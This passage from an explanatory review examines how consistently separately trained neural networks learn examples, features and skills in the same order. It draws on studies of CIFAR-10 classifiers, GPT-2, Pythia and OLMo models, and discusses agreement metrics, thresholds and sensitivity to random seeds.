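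Pliushch and colleagues disagree. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and still found agreement, using a stricter score that divides the number of images all five networks got right by the number at least one got right. They mainly compared this score with the lowest agreement that the networks' accuracy allowed, which is easy to exceed. Five independent networks with 75% accuracy could in principle have no image that all five get right, but on average they would all be right on about 24% of the images. In their other experiments, agreement also exceeded the level expected from independent networks. The two studies used different datasets, networks and training settings, so each result may hold under its own conditions. For example, an image might be easier to memorise in every run if its random label happens to match those of similar images, and a larger dataset contains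 more similar images.

### A common path through the space of predictions

Agreement scores record only whether an answer is right. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues compared the probabilities that networks assign to each class. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, using six network designs, ten random seeds, and different training methods, batch sizes and data alterations. They saved each network about 70 times, which gave them 151,407 usable checkpoints.

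Each checkpoint assigns ten probabilities to each of the 50,000 training images. The ten must add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely, and a checkpoint is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues calculated the distance between two checkpoints on one image by multiplying the two probabilities for each class, taking the square root of each product, adding the roots, and taking minus the logarithm of the sum. If one network assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog, and another assigns 50% to each, the distance is −ln(√0.45 + √0.05), or about 0.11. The overall distance is the average over all the images.

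They then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved these distances. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure on the training images and 63% on the test images, and fifty accounted for 98% and 95%. To compare whole training runs, they matched checkpoints by their progress from uniform guessing towards the correct labels, so that differences in speed would not count as differences in path. Network design affected the path most, followed by the training method. Runs that differed only in their starting weights stayed very close together. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one, but moved further along it with each update. Networks first trained on random labels started elsewhere but soon joined the common path.

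Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks share a path because they all fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. If every image improved at the same rate, a network would take the most direct route from guessing to the correct labels, and none of the networks did. This explanation fits the results of Hacohen and colleagues. The small number of dimensions is not strong evidence for it, though, because runs that begin with nearly uniform predictions and end near the same labels will have a lot in common whatever happens in between. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on artificial data that varied equally in every direction, ten dimensions still captured 87% of the structure.

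*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes linear models, whose training paths look similar to those of deep networks. The number of dimensions the linear models' paths span depends on how unequal in strength the patterns in the input data are, how large the starting weights are compared with the solution, and how many updates training takes. The strength of the patterns and the size of the starting weights also determine the order of learning in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. A common path and a common order could therefore have the same causes without one proving the other.

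### From examples to features

If two runs relied on features that worked for different images, they would get different images right, and many agreement scores would fall between the peaks. The two-peaked histograms rule this out as a large effect on ordinary test images. Pliushch and colleagues similarly conclude that networks that learn the same examples first are more likely to learn the same internal representations.

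The inference is much weaker for features that usually occur together. Pratik Chaudhari, who worked on the low-dimensional path study, points out in Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* that one person might tell cats from dogs by their whiskers and another by the shape of their ears. He adds, "We believe these networks are finding the same relevant features". That may be true, but the study measured only the networks' predictions.

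Suppose half of all runs used whiskers and half used ears, and the two features led to different answers on only 2% of the images. Those images would have agreement scores of about 0.5 and form a small bump between two large peaks, while the scores of the other 98% would be unaffected. The split would be even harder to see in group averages. Two random groups of 13 runs would usually each contain both kinds, so their average scores would be similar even on the 2%. A correlation of 0.99 between groups is therefore compatible with two distinct types of network.

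To detect such a split, researchers need images on which the candidate features lead to different answers, and those images are often unlike the training data. Hacohen and colleagues showed their 27 ResNet-50s images from outside ImageNet. The correct labels weren't among the networks' options, so the researchers measured the largest share of networks that gave the same answer. Agreement was highest on ordinary ImageNet test images and fell as the images became less natural and less like the training data, from photographs of indoor scenes to artificially generated pictures and random pixels, but it always stayed above chance. The fall could mean that the networks rely on different features that happen to lead to the same answers on ImageNet. It could also mean that small differences between networks with the same features are enough to change the answer when no available label fits.

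## Language models: the order in which skills appear

A language model learns many skills while training on one task, predicting the next word of a text. Researchers can test each skill separately at every checkpoint, so most of the evidence about the order in which networks learn skills, rather than examples, comes from language models. The first studies trained small models several times from different seeds. More recent studies follow much larger models, but usually only one run of each.

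### Grammar tests on repeated runs

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained four copies of a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from different seeds. They tested the copies on BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar challenges with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable ("Galileo had talked to Bell") and the other contains an error ("This car had talked to Bell"). A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

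The 67 accuracies at one checkpoint form what Choshen and colleagues call a performance vector:

performance vector = (accuracy on challenge 1, accuracy on challenge 2, ..., accuracy on challenge 67)

The correlation between two checkpoints' score vectors is high when the models do relatively well on the same challenges, even if one model is better overall. Before training, the correlation between models trained from different seeds was 0. After 10,000 steps it was already high, although the models were still poor at predicting text, and it stayed high for the rest of training.

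Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so Choshen and colleagues matched their checkpoints by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Matched in this way, a 4-layer and a 12-layer GPT-2 had performance vectors that correlated above 0.9. They also tended to get the same individual sentence pairs right. The measure here was Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

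kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa averaged 0.83. Two models that are each right on 67% of pairs, the small model's best average, would agree on about 56% of pairs by chance. At a kappa of 0.83, they agree on about 92%.

A correlation between performance vectors is imperfect evidence of a shared order. The models solved some challenges almost at once, and on others their accuracy fell towards 0 as training went on. Challenges at these extremes make any two vectors correlate, even if the runs learned the rest in different orders. Comparing the small model with checkpoints from the middle of the larger model's training gives better evidence. The correlation peaked when the two had about the same average accuracy, and fell again once the small model had overtaken the checkpoint. If the models had learned the challenges in different orders, they would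 often have been good at different challenges even when their average accuracy was the same.

The falling accuracies show that a model can pass a test early without learning the rule behind it. On one challenge, a model can get a perfect score by always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself". The models did well on this challenge early in training and later got worse. The order that the runs share is therefore partly a sequence of shortcuts that the models pick up and then drop.

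Changing the training text had more effect than changing the seed. Choshen and colleagues trained three more copies on web pages, film subtitles and news, and these agreed less well with the original models, although the gap narrowed with training. The type of network seemed to matter less. The small GPT-2's strengths were closer to those of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, than to those of a large GPT-2.

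5-gram models, which aren't neural networks, didn't follow this pattern. They predict each word from counts of what followed the same four words in the training text. A 5-gram model and the small GPT-2 could have the same average accuracy but quite different strengths. As with AdaBoost and the image classifiers, the data alone don't determine the order.

### Forty-eight seeds

Four seeds are too few to tell how often two particular skills appear in a different order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on 181 megabytes of text and gave each one 96 language tests every 100 training steps. All 48 ended above chance on 64 of the tests. For each run, the researchers ranked the tests by the step at which accuracy reached 90% of its final value. The average correlation between two runs' rankings was 0.743, higher than in any of 1,000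 repetitions with shuffled ranks.

This figure is the correlation between single runs. The formula used earlier for the image classifiers predicts a correlation of about 0.97 between averages of 13 such runs, close to the 0.99 that Hacohen and colleagues found for groups of 13.

The dating rule is unreliable for skills that a run barely learns, because chance accuracy on these tests is 50%. If a run finishes at 55% on a test, the rule's threshold is 90% of that, or 49.5%, which an untrained model can reach by guessing. The rule then dates the skill to the start of training.

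Evanson and colleagues also compared the models with children. They took three kinds of sentence that Hebrew-speaking children learn to produce in a fixed order: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. They matched each kind with a test of subject-verb agreement. Of the 48 runs, 46 learned the three skills in the children's order, compared with 8 expected by chance, so the order of these skills is close to fixed across seeds.

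But the overall scores overstated how much grammar the runs had learned. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun. When Evanson and colleagues tested sentences in which the two nouns differed in number, the models never rose above chance on relative clauses and barely reached chance on questions. A GPT-2 pretrained on far more data got over 75% of these sentences right. The overall scores alone would suggest that all the runs learned about relative clauses last, when in fact they had learned a rule of thumb that usually gives the same answer.

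The models also learned the skills in parallel. Evanson and colleagues sorted the tests into early, middle and late groups, and in all three groups 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps. The order therefore mainly reflects when the models finished learning each skill. The patterns in Saxe and colleagues' linear network also all grow from the start, but at different rates.

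It remains unclear why models finish learning some skills before others. Simple sentences are both more common than nested ones and easier to process, and Evanson and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Word frequency explains most of the order

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) measured how a word's frequency affects when a model learns it. The researchers trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights five times, each time with new starting weights and a new shuffle of the text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and tracked the models' predictions for a million tokens (words or pieces of words), each in its own context.

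Their measure was surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and 1 in 1,000 gives about 10 bits. A token's age of acquisition is the training step at which its smoothed surprisal curve first gets halfway from random guessing to its minimum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives 15.6 bits, so if a run's lowest surprisal for a token is 3.6 bits, the age of acquisition is the step at which the curve first falls to 9.6 bits.

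These ages correlated at 0.84 between runs. But a token's frequency in the training text explained 76% of the variation in them, and adding five other properties of the token and its context raised this only to 78%. The models tended to learn frequent tokens earlier, just as common skills are learned first in Michaud and colleagues' model.

We can estimate the correlation between two runs for tokens of equal frequency. We assume that chance variation is independent between runs, and scale the ages so that their variance in one run is 1. A correlation of 0.84 then means that 0.84 of the variance is shared and 0.16 is noise. Chang and colleagues averaged the ages over five runs, which reduces the noise to 0.032 and the total variance to 0.872. Frequency explains 76% of that total, or about 0.67. This leaves about 0.17 of shared variance that frequency doesn't explain. In a single run there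 is also 0.16 of noise, so the correlation among equally frequent tokens would be 0.17/0.33, or about 0.5. Runs therefore learn common words before rare ones very consistently, but the order in which they learn equally frequent ones is only moderately consistent.

The surprisal of a single token often jumps or drops suddenly partway through training, at similar points in different runs. The runs used the training text in different orders, so these changes can't come from the text a model has just been trained on. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. This is compatible with the parallel learning that Evanson and colleagues saw, because a broad skill can improve from the start even if particular predictions within it depend on earlier learning.

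### Longer and longer word sequences

Chang and colleagues also found that at step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, most completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions were closest to word frequencies around step 1,000, and later came closest to the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five.

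Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression in 1,418 checkpoints from training runs of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including the PolyPythias runs. They also trained three architectures themselves, with six seeds each: a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. A transformer, the usual design for language models, uses earlier words directly, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text. For each seed, all three architectures trained on the same text in the same order.

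From step 80 onwards, the probabilities these models gave to test words correlated at 0.93 or more, both between seeds and between architectures. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the largest, and perhaps the decisive, influence on the phases. The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger models generally went through the phases earlier in Pythia, a family of openly released transformers, but later in another family.

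The figure of 0.93 may be only weak evidence about skills, because three simple quantities could account for most of it. Michaelov and colleagues could predict the models' probabilities from a word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At its best, early in training, this prediction explained between 86% and 98% of the variance. If the same weighted sum of the three explained 90% of the variance in each of two models, and the remainder was unrelated, the two models' probabilities would still correlate at 0.90.

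The 18 new runs also lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In longer runs, the three quantities explained less of the variance as training went on, though still at least half. The largest Pythia models deviated most from these quantities, and began to outperform smaller models on standard benchmarks during that later phase. The agreement from step 80 is therefore evidence mainly about early training, before the more demanding skills appear.

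### Larger models and the implicit curriculum

Studies of larger models have tested those skills directly and found that grammar still comes early. *CxMP* (2026) reports that OLMo-2, an openly released family of models, solved about 80% of BLiMP after training on 50 billion tokens and gained only a percentage point or two after that, while its understanding of what grammatical constructions mean developed more slowly. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) likewise found that models in the Pythia and OLMo 3 families learned word forms and syntax before their internal representations of word meaning settled.

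Language models seem to learn arithmetic in roughly the order schools teach it. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), the 12-billion-weight Pythia model did best at first on adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By training step 57,000 it did about as well on simple first-grade word problems, and about halfway through training it began to handle squares and cubes, a sixth-grade topic. This was a single run, so it doesn't show whether the order repeats.

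In a 2026 study of 91 tasks, Liu and colleagues proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in a stable order, that this order is consistent across models, and that combined skills emerge after their component skills. They tested ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when its accuracy first passed 80%.

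The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change the case of letters, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate, and finally to do many harder and combined tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

Models of similar ability tended to agree most closely. The 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 correlated at 0.92 with a Pythia model of similar size, but at only 0.80 and 0.72 with the two larger OLMo-2 models. Choshen and colleagues' small models also had the most similar strengths when their average accuracy was equal.

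### Combined tasks and their components

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composites that chain simple operations. One composite is turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires changing the verb form and capitalizing the letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In the other 22, it emerged before at least one of them, including three where it emerged before both.

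The 54 cases are weaker evidence for a curriculum than they may seem. Suppose a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get both right only 72% of the time. Both simple tasks will then have passed the 80% threshold before the composite does, even if combining the operations takes no further learning.

The 22 inversions are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that models don't always solve a composite by performing its components as tested. All three cases in which the composite preceded both components involve finding a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the model has to give the first letter of a whole phrase, "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it has to give the first letter of a single word, sometimes after translating it. Giving the first letter of a translation may also be easier than producing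 the whole word. Liu and colleagues caution that the dependencies are part of the tasks' design and need not exist inside the model.

Liu and colleagues report a link between the order in which skills appear and the models' internal activity. For each task, they computed a vector that summarises the model's activity when it performs the task correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, so they could predict the curve of a composite task they had left out from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The average error grew for every model when they used only simple tasks to make the predictions. But each prediction uses other curves from the same model, so accurate predictions don't show that two training runs would have the same curves.

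### How the threshold can reorder two skills

The accuracies below are invented to show how the choice of threshold can change the order in which two skills appear. A strong model and a weak one learn to form plurals at the same rate, but only the strong model learns the capitals of countries well.

| Step | Plurals, both models | Capitals, strong model | Capitals, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 10% | 10% |
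| 2,000 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 65% | 60% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 85% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 82% | 90% | 20% |

Within a single training run, the order in which the strong model learns plurals and capitals depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it learns plurals at step 2,000 and capitals at step 3,000. With a threshold of 80%, it learns capitals at step 4,000 and plurals at step 5,000.

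With the fixed 50% threshold, both models learned plurals first. The result changes if each skill is dated instead to the step at which a model reaches half of its own best score. For plurals, that is 41%, which both models reach at step 2,000. For capitals, it is 45% in the strong model, reached at step 3,000, but only 10% in the weak one, reached at step 1,000. The two models then seem to learn the skills in opposite orders, and the weak model is counted as learning capitals first even though it can hardly do them.

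Liu and colleagues compared rules of both kinds on nine of their models, which form 36 pairs:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy passes 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy reaches 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

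In some pairs, one model is much weaker than the other, and the correlation drops under the relative rules as it does in the invented example. The largest OLMo-2 model and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model correlate at 0.72 when the threshold is a fixed 50%, but at 0.09 when it is half of each model's best score.

However, differences in ability don't fully explain why some pairs of models correlate more than others. With the threshold at half of the best score, the smallest and largest Pythia models correlate at 0.75 despite a thirtyfold difference in size. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models of the same size that trained on very different mixtures of text and code, correlate at only 0.49. With the threshold at 80%, the LLM360 pair correlates more strongly, at 0.63 compared with 0.52 for the Pythia pair, so I wouldn't read much into any single pair.

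Fixed thresholds are better for measuring when a model becomes able to do something, but they mix agreement in learning speed with agreement in final accuracy. If every model ends with low accuracy on a task, they all reach the threshold late or never, however quickly they learn. Part of the 0.86 therefore reflects agreement about which tasks are hard. The relative rules remove much of that agreement, but they also count skills that a model barely has.

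The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of threshold. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compared small models' accuracy with the log-probability they gave to correct answers. The log-probability got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than the models passed the accuracy test, when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. If the ratio between these two times differs from one skill to another, the order of the skills can depend on the measure. For example, a skill that passes the accuracy test at step 3,000 with a ratio of 15 would reach the log-probability halfway point at step 200, while one that passes at step 1,500 with a ratio of 3 would reach it at step 500. The skill that came first by accuracy would then come second by log-probability.

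Chang and colleagues use a halfway rule of this kind to define age of acquisition, and they found a related problem. They looked at 122 tokens that were among the least predictable from the preceding four words and had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. In 96% of these cases, the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. The rule had placed tokens that the models never learned at the front of the order because of a tiny early improvement.

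### Tasks that neither model learned

Unlearned tasks share last place, which raises Liu and colleagues' correlations by an amount that depends on how many tasks go unlearned. Of the 91 tasks, 12 are composites that end by spelling a word backwards, and these usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training.

Suppose two models both fail on those 12 tasks and have a rank correlation of 0.71 on the other 79. Their correlation over all 91 tasks is then 0.81. If both models failed on the same 30 tasks, a correlation of 0.39 on the other 61 would also give 0.81 overall.

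Ranking failed tasks joint last may also help to explain why models of similar ability agree most closely, since they probably fail on similar sets of tasks.

*Coupled Scaling* (2026) avoids the problem by taking two tasks at a time and checking whether two models learned them in the same order, leaving out ties and tasks without a date. It repeats the comparison with five thresholds from 30% to 70%, and with measures that need no threshold, such as the point where accuracy rises fastest. When accuracy barely changes during training, random fluctuations can still decide which of two tasks comes first.

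Small tests add to the noise. Several of Liu and colleagues' tasks have only 20 questions, and one has five. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it could pass an 80% threshold early by chance. On their largest letter tests, which have 190 questions, the standard error is about 3 points.

### Recipes and seeds

Liu and colleagues compared ten different recipes, with one run of each. Two runs of the same recipe would probably agree more closely, because they differ in fewer ways. Consistent with this, Evanson and colleagues found agreement of 0.743 between seeds, using a threshold of 90% of each run's own final accuracy, while Liu and colleagues found 0.50 to 0.53 between recipes with relative thresholds. However, the two studies used different tasks.

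A new seed also makes little difference to how well a model does on most grammatical skills. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared models from three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best and worst seed was 0.061, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of the cases the gap was at least 0.16, or about 8 points.

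Some skills vary much more from run to run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one good at the longer sums and one bad at them, and only the random seed determined which group a run fell into. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia. It found that certain abilities appear suddenly, at random points during training, when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for the task.

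Skills like these have no fixed place in the order. A rank correlation over a long list of tasks can easily miss them, just as it can miss a swap between two competing features.

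## How far the predictions of separate runs agree during training

Accuracy on a skill is an average over many questions, so two runs can learn the same skills in the same order, with the same accuracy at each step, and still get different questions right. Researchers have compared individual predictions across separate runs and found that small language models disagree quite often.

### Shared phases in fifty runs

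Most of the evidence comes from the PolyPythias runs of van der Wal and colleagues. The models come in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and every run trained on the Pile, a large collection of English documents.

By most measures, the runs go through the same changes at about the same time. The probes for parts of speech, named entities and similar properties start to succeed around step 1,000 and nearly reach their final scores by about step 10,000. After that, the models' internal representations change more and more slowly. Van der Wal and colleagues also used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to sort the checkpoints into five states based on measures such as the average size of the weights. The runs with 160 million weights moved from one state to the next at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and the timing typically varied by less than 2,000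 steps between seeds.

Part of this regularity may come from the training settings. In every run, the learning rate rises over roughly the first 2,000 steps and then falls on a fixed schedule, and the representations change at a speed that roughly follows the learning rate.

Two of the fifty runs did not follow the pattern. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size (seeds 3 and 4). Their training loss jumped suddenly, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The statistics of their weights became unusual long before their test scores fell. Even without these two runs, the timing of the phases varied most at the largest size.

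### What a kappa of 0.5 means

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions, including a set of school science questions called ARC Easy. They used Cohen's kappa, which has the same formula as the kappa for the grammar tests but compares only two sets of answers at a time, in this case those of one run and those of seed 0. If there are four options and both runs pick each of them equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they agree on

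25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5%

of the questions, and give different answers to three in every eight.

Kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, which would mean agreement on about 78% of questions. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because the models all preferred the same wrong answers. The models had only just begun to do better than chance, so the peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Models at this stage still depend heavily on word frequency, which could favour the same options in every run.

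The researchers also compared each checkpoint with the final model from the same run. At step 1,000 the kappa for this comparison was only about 0.5, so a run agreed more with other runs than with its own final model. After step 10,000, agreement with the final model rose steadily while agreement between runs stayed flat, which means the runs were settling on different answers.

The runs agree partly because they are often right. Suppose that two models share only their accuracy, that all questions are equally hard, and that all wrong options are equally tempting. If both models are right half the time, they give the same answer to a third of the questions, and kappa is 0.11. If both are right 80% of the time, they agree on 65%, and kappa is 0.54. A kappa of 0.5 therefore implies a good deal of shared behaviour beyond accuracy in weak models, but may imply almost none in strong ones.

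### Four phases of convergence and divergence

Multiple-choice answers record only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities that a model gives to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models with probabilities P and Q is

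KL = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

The result is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as P favours tokens that Q considers unlikely. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile, using five of the ten seeds at each size. They found four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
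|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Almost constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Tokens in proportion to their overall frequency | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that begin to depend on the context | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Tokens that depend more and more on the context | Falls slowly in larger models |

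The first three phases take up 1.4% of training. The last phase begins around when induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide. Larger models reconverge faster. The smallest hardly reconverge, and finish training about as far apart as they started.

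By this measure the runs are most alike around step 256, whereas kappa peaked around step 1,000. The two results are compatible, because probabilities can diverge before the preferred answer changes. Van der Wal and colleagues also tested no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 3,000, so it is uncertain exactly when kappa peaked.

Fehlauer and colleagues argue that correlations, which many earlier studies used, can hide differences between runs' predictions. Two models that predict only from word frequency would have a correlation near 1 even if one were far more confident than the other. Conversely, two untrained models would have a correlation near 0, although both give nearly equal probabilities to everything. The correlation of 0.93 that Michaelov and colleagues found from step 80 onwards is therefore compatible with predictions diverging sharply between steps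 256 and 2,000.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when they used the sentence pairs of BLiMP instead of ordinary text. They also tested MultiBERT, a different family of models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. MultiBERT has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the early phases can't be seen, but the later checkpoints again show divergence followed by slow reconvergence.

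### How models can improve and grow less alike

The loss of these models falls throughout training, including during the phase of sharp divergence. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that "tea", "coffee", "sand" and "wool" are equally common overall, but that "a cup of" is followed by "tea" half the time and by "coffee" the other half. The probabilities below are in the order tea, coffee, sand, wool.

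| Stage | Run 1 | Run 2 | Loss of each run | KL between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency only | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Some use of context | 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 20%, 70%, 5%, 5% | 1.42 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Good use of context | 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.03 bits | 0 bits |

At the second stage both runs have improved by learning that a cup doesn't hold sand or wool, but one overestimates the probability of tea and the other that of coffee. Training pushes each run towards the true probabilities and does nothing to keep the runs close to each other. If both reached the true probabilities they would agree, so they can differ only while at least one has not reached them.

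At positions where the next token is rare, the runs end up further apart than they were before training. They started close together only because they all gave every token about the same tiny probability. Each run then moved away from that starting point and had few examples of rare tokens to correct whatever it happened to learn first. This explanation fits the data, though Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test it directly. Even at these positions, the loss fell almost continuously, so the runs were improving as they separated.

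Runs also end up agreeing more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the largest models, runs agree no more on nouns at the end of training than they did before it, and on some kinds of noun they agree less. Frequency explains part of this, since function words are common, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported the same conclusions. Much of the agreement between runs is therefore on words that carry little of a text's meaning.

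### How much of the variation is noise

Differences in total score between runs are a separate matter, because some arise only from the limited number of test examples. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured these differences for image classifiers by training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

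The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. If some seeds produced better networks, more of their advantage should have carried over to the second half.

Jordan found that the networks' errors were almost independent once the difficulty of each image was taken into account. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. If a fraction e of runs gets a given image wrong, and there are n images, independence implies

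variance of test accuracy = (sum of e × (1 − e) over all images) / n²

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, just below the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Only the remaining variance reflects real differences in quality between runs. These rounded figures put the standard deviation of those differences at √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, and Jordan's own estimate is 0.033.

The networks were almost equally accurate, but they did not all get the same images right. If each run has a chance e of getting an image wrong, the chance that exactly one of two runs is right is 2e(1 − e). Jordan's figures imply that this happens on about 420 of the 10,000 test images, even though the two runs' total scores typically differ by only about 20 images. If every image had been equally hard, the number would have been about 1,050. Disagreement is therefore less than half of what it would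 otherwise be because the same images tend to be hard for both runs, and chance seems to decide most of what remains.

Jordan found exceptions in which the seed made a real difference to a model's quality. The standard deviation of true accuracy was about 0.52 points with only four epochs of training. It was 2.08 points when Jordan fine-tuned the older language model BERT-Large, ten times the figure for the smaller BERT-Base. It was also much larger for image classifiers on pictures unlike their training data. Other studies have found large differences on such pictures between runs with matching scores.

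### A change to a single weight

Jordan also confirmed an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of one starting weight can be enough to produce the usual amount of disagreement between runs, although the result depended on the length of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) measured how this sensitivity changes during training. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed, so any difference at the end had to come from that change.

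To compare the finished networks, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and recorded how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two networks' own losses:

barrier = highest value of [loss of the mixture − the same mixture of the two losses]

A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means they have reached separate solutions, even if they are equally accurate.

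For a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier. Half a percent of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect. By the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. Networks were more stable when they had fewer, wider layers or when their learning rate rose more slowly at first, but combining the two didn't remove the barriers completely.

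Two networks can also look different only because their neurons are in a different order, which does not affect what they compute. Altıntaş and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers stayed just as high. A better matching method might lower them. But the networks' internal activity also differed more when the barrier was higher. Averaging the outputs of two networks gave better accuracy when the networks were less similar, as expected if they made different mistakes. The networks therefore probably compute different functions.

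Networks trained separately may not compute very different functions. Mao and colleagues found that the predictions of image classifiers trained from different starting weights stay very close. Two networks can lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape and disagree on only a few percent of images. The distance between the copies' weights also did not grow exponentially, which supports Stein and Raidl's doubts about comparing training with the formula from population biology.

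Starting from a pretrained network makes the outcome far more stable, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT from three checkpoints, and the fully pretrained one produced the highest barriers on two language tasks. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned the OLMo language model on mathematics problems.

### Starting weights against data order

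If changing one weight can lead a run to a different solution, the effect of the starting weights is hard to separate from that of the data order. This may be why earlier studies disagreed. Jordan's review lists two that found the starting weights more important for image classifiers (one of them only at low learning rates) and one that found the data order more important.

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied special versions of the PolyPythia language model runs with 160 million weights. Three runs were meant to differ only in their starting weights, and another three only in their data order. They measured which training texts moved each model closest to its final weights at each stage. The pattern was highly consistent across the first three runs and slightly less so across the other three,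 and they concluded that data order may have the larger effect.

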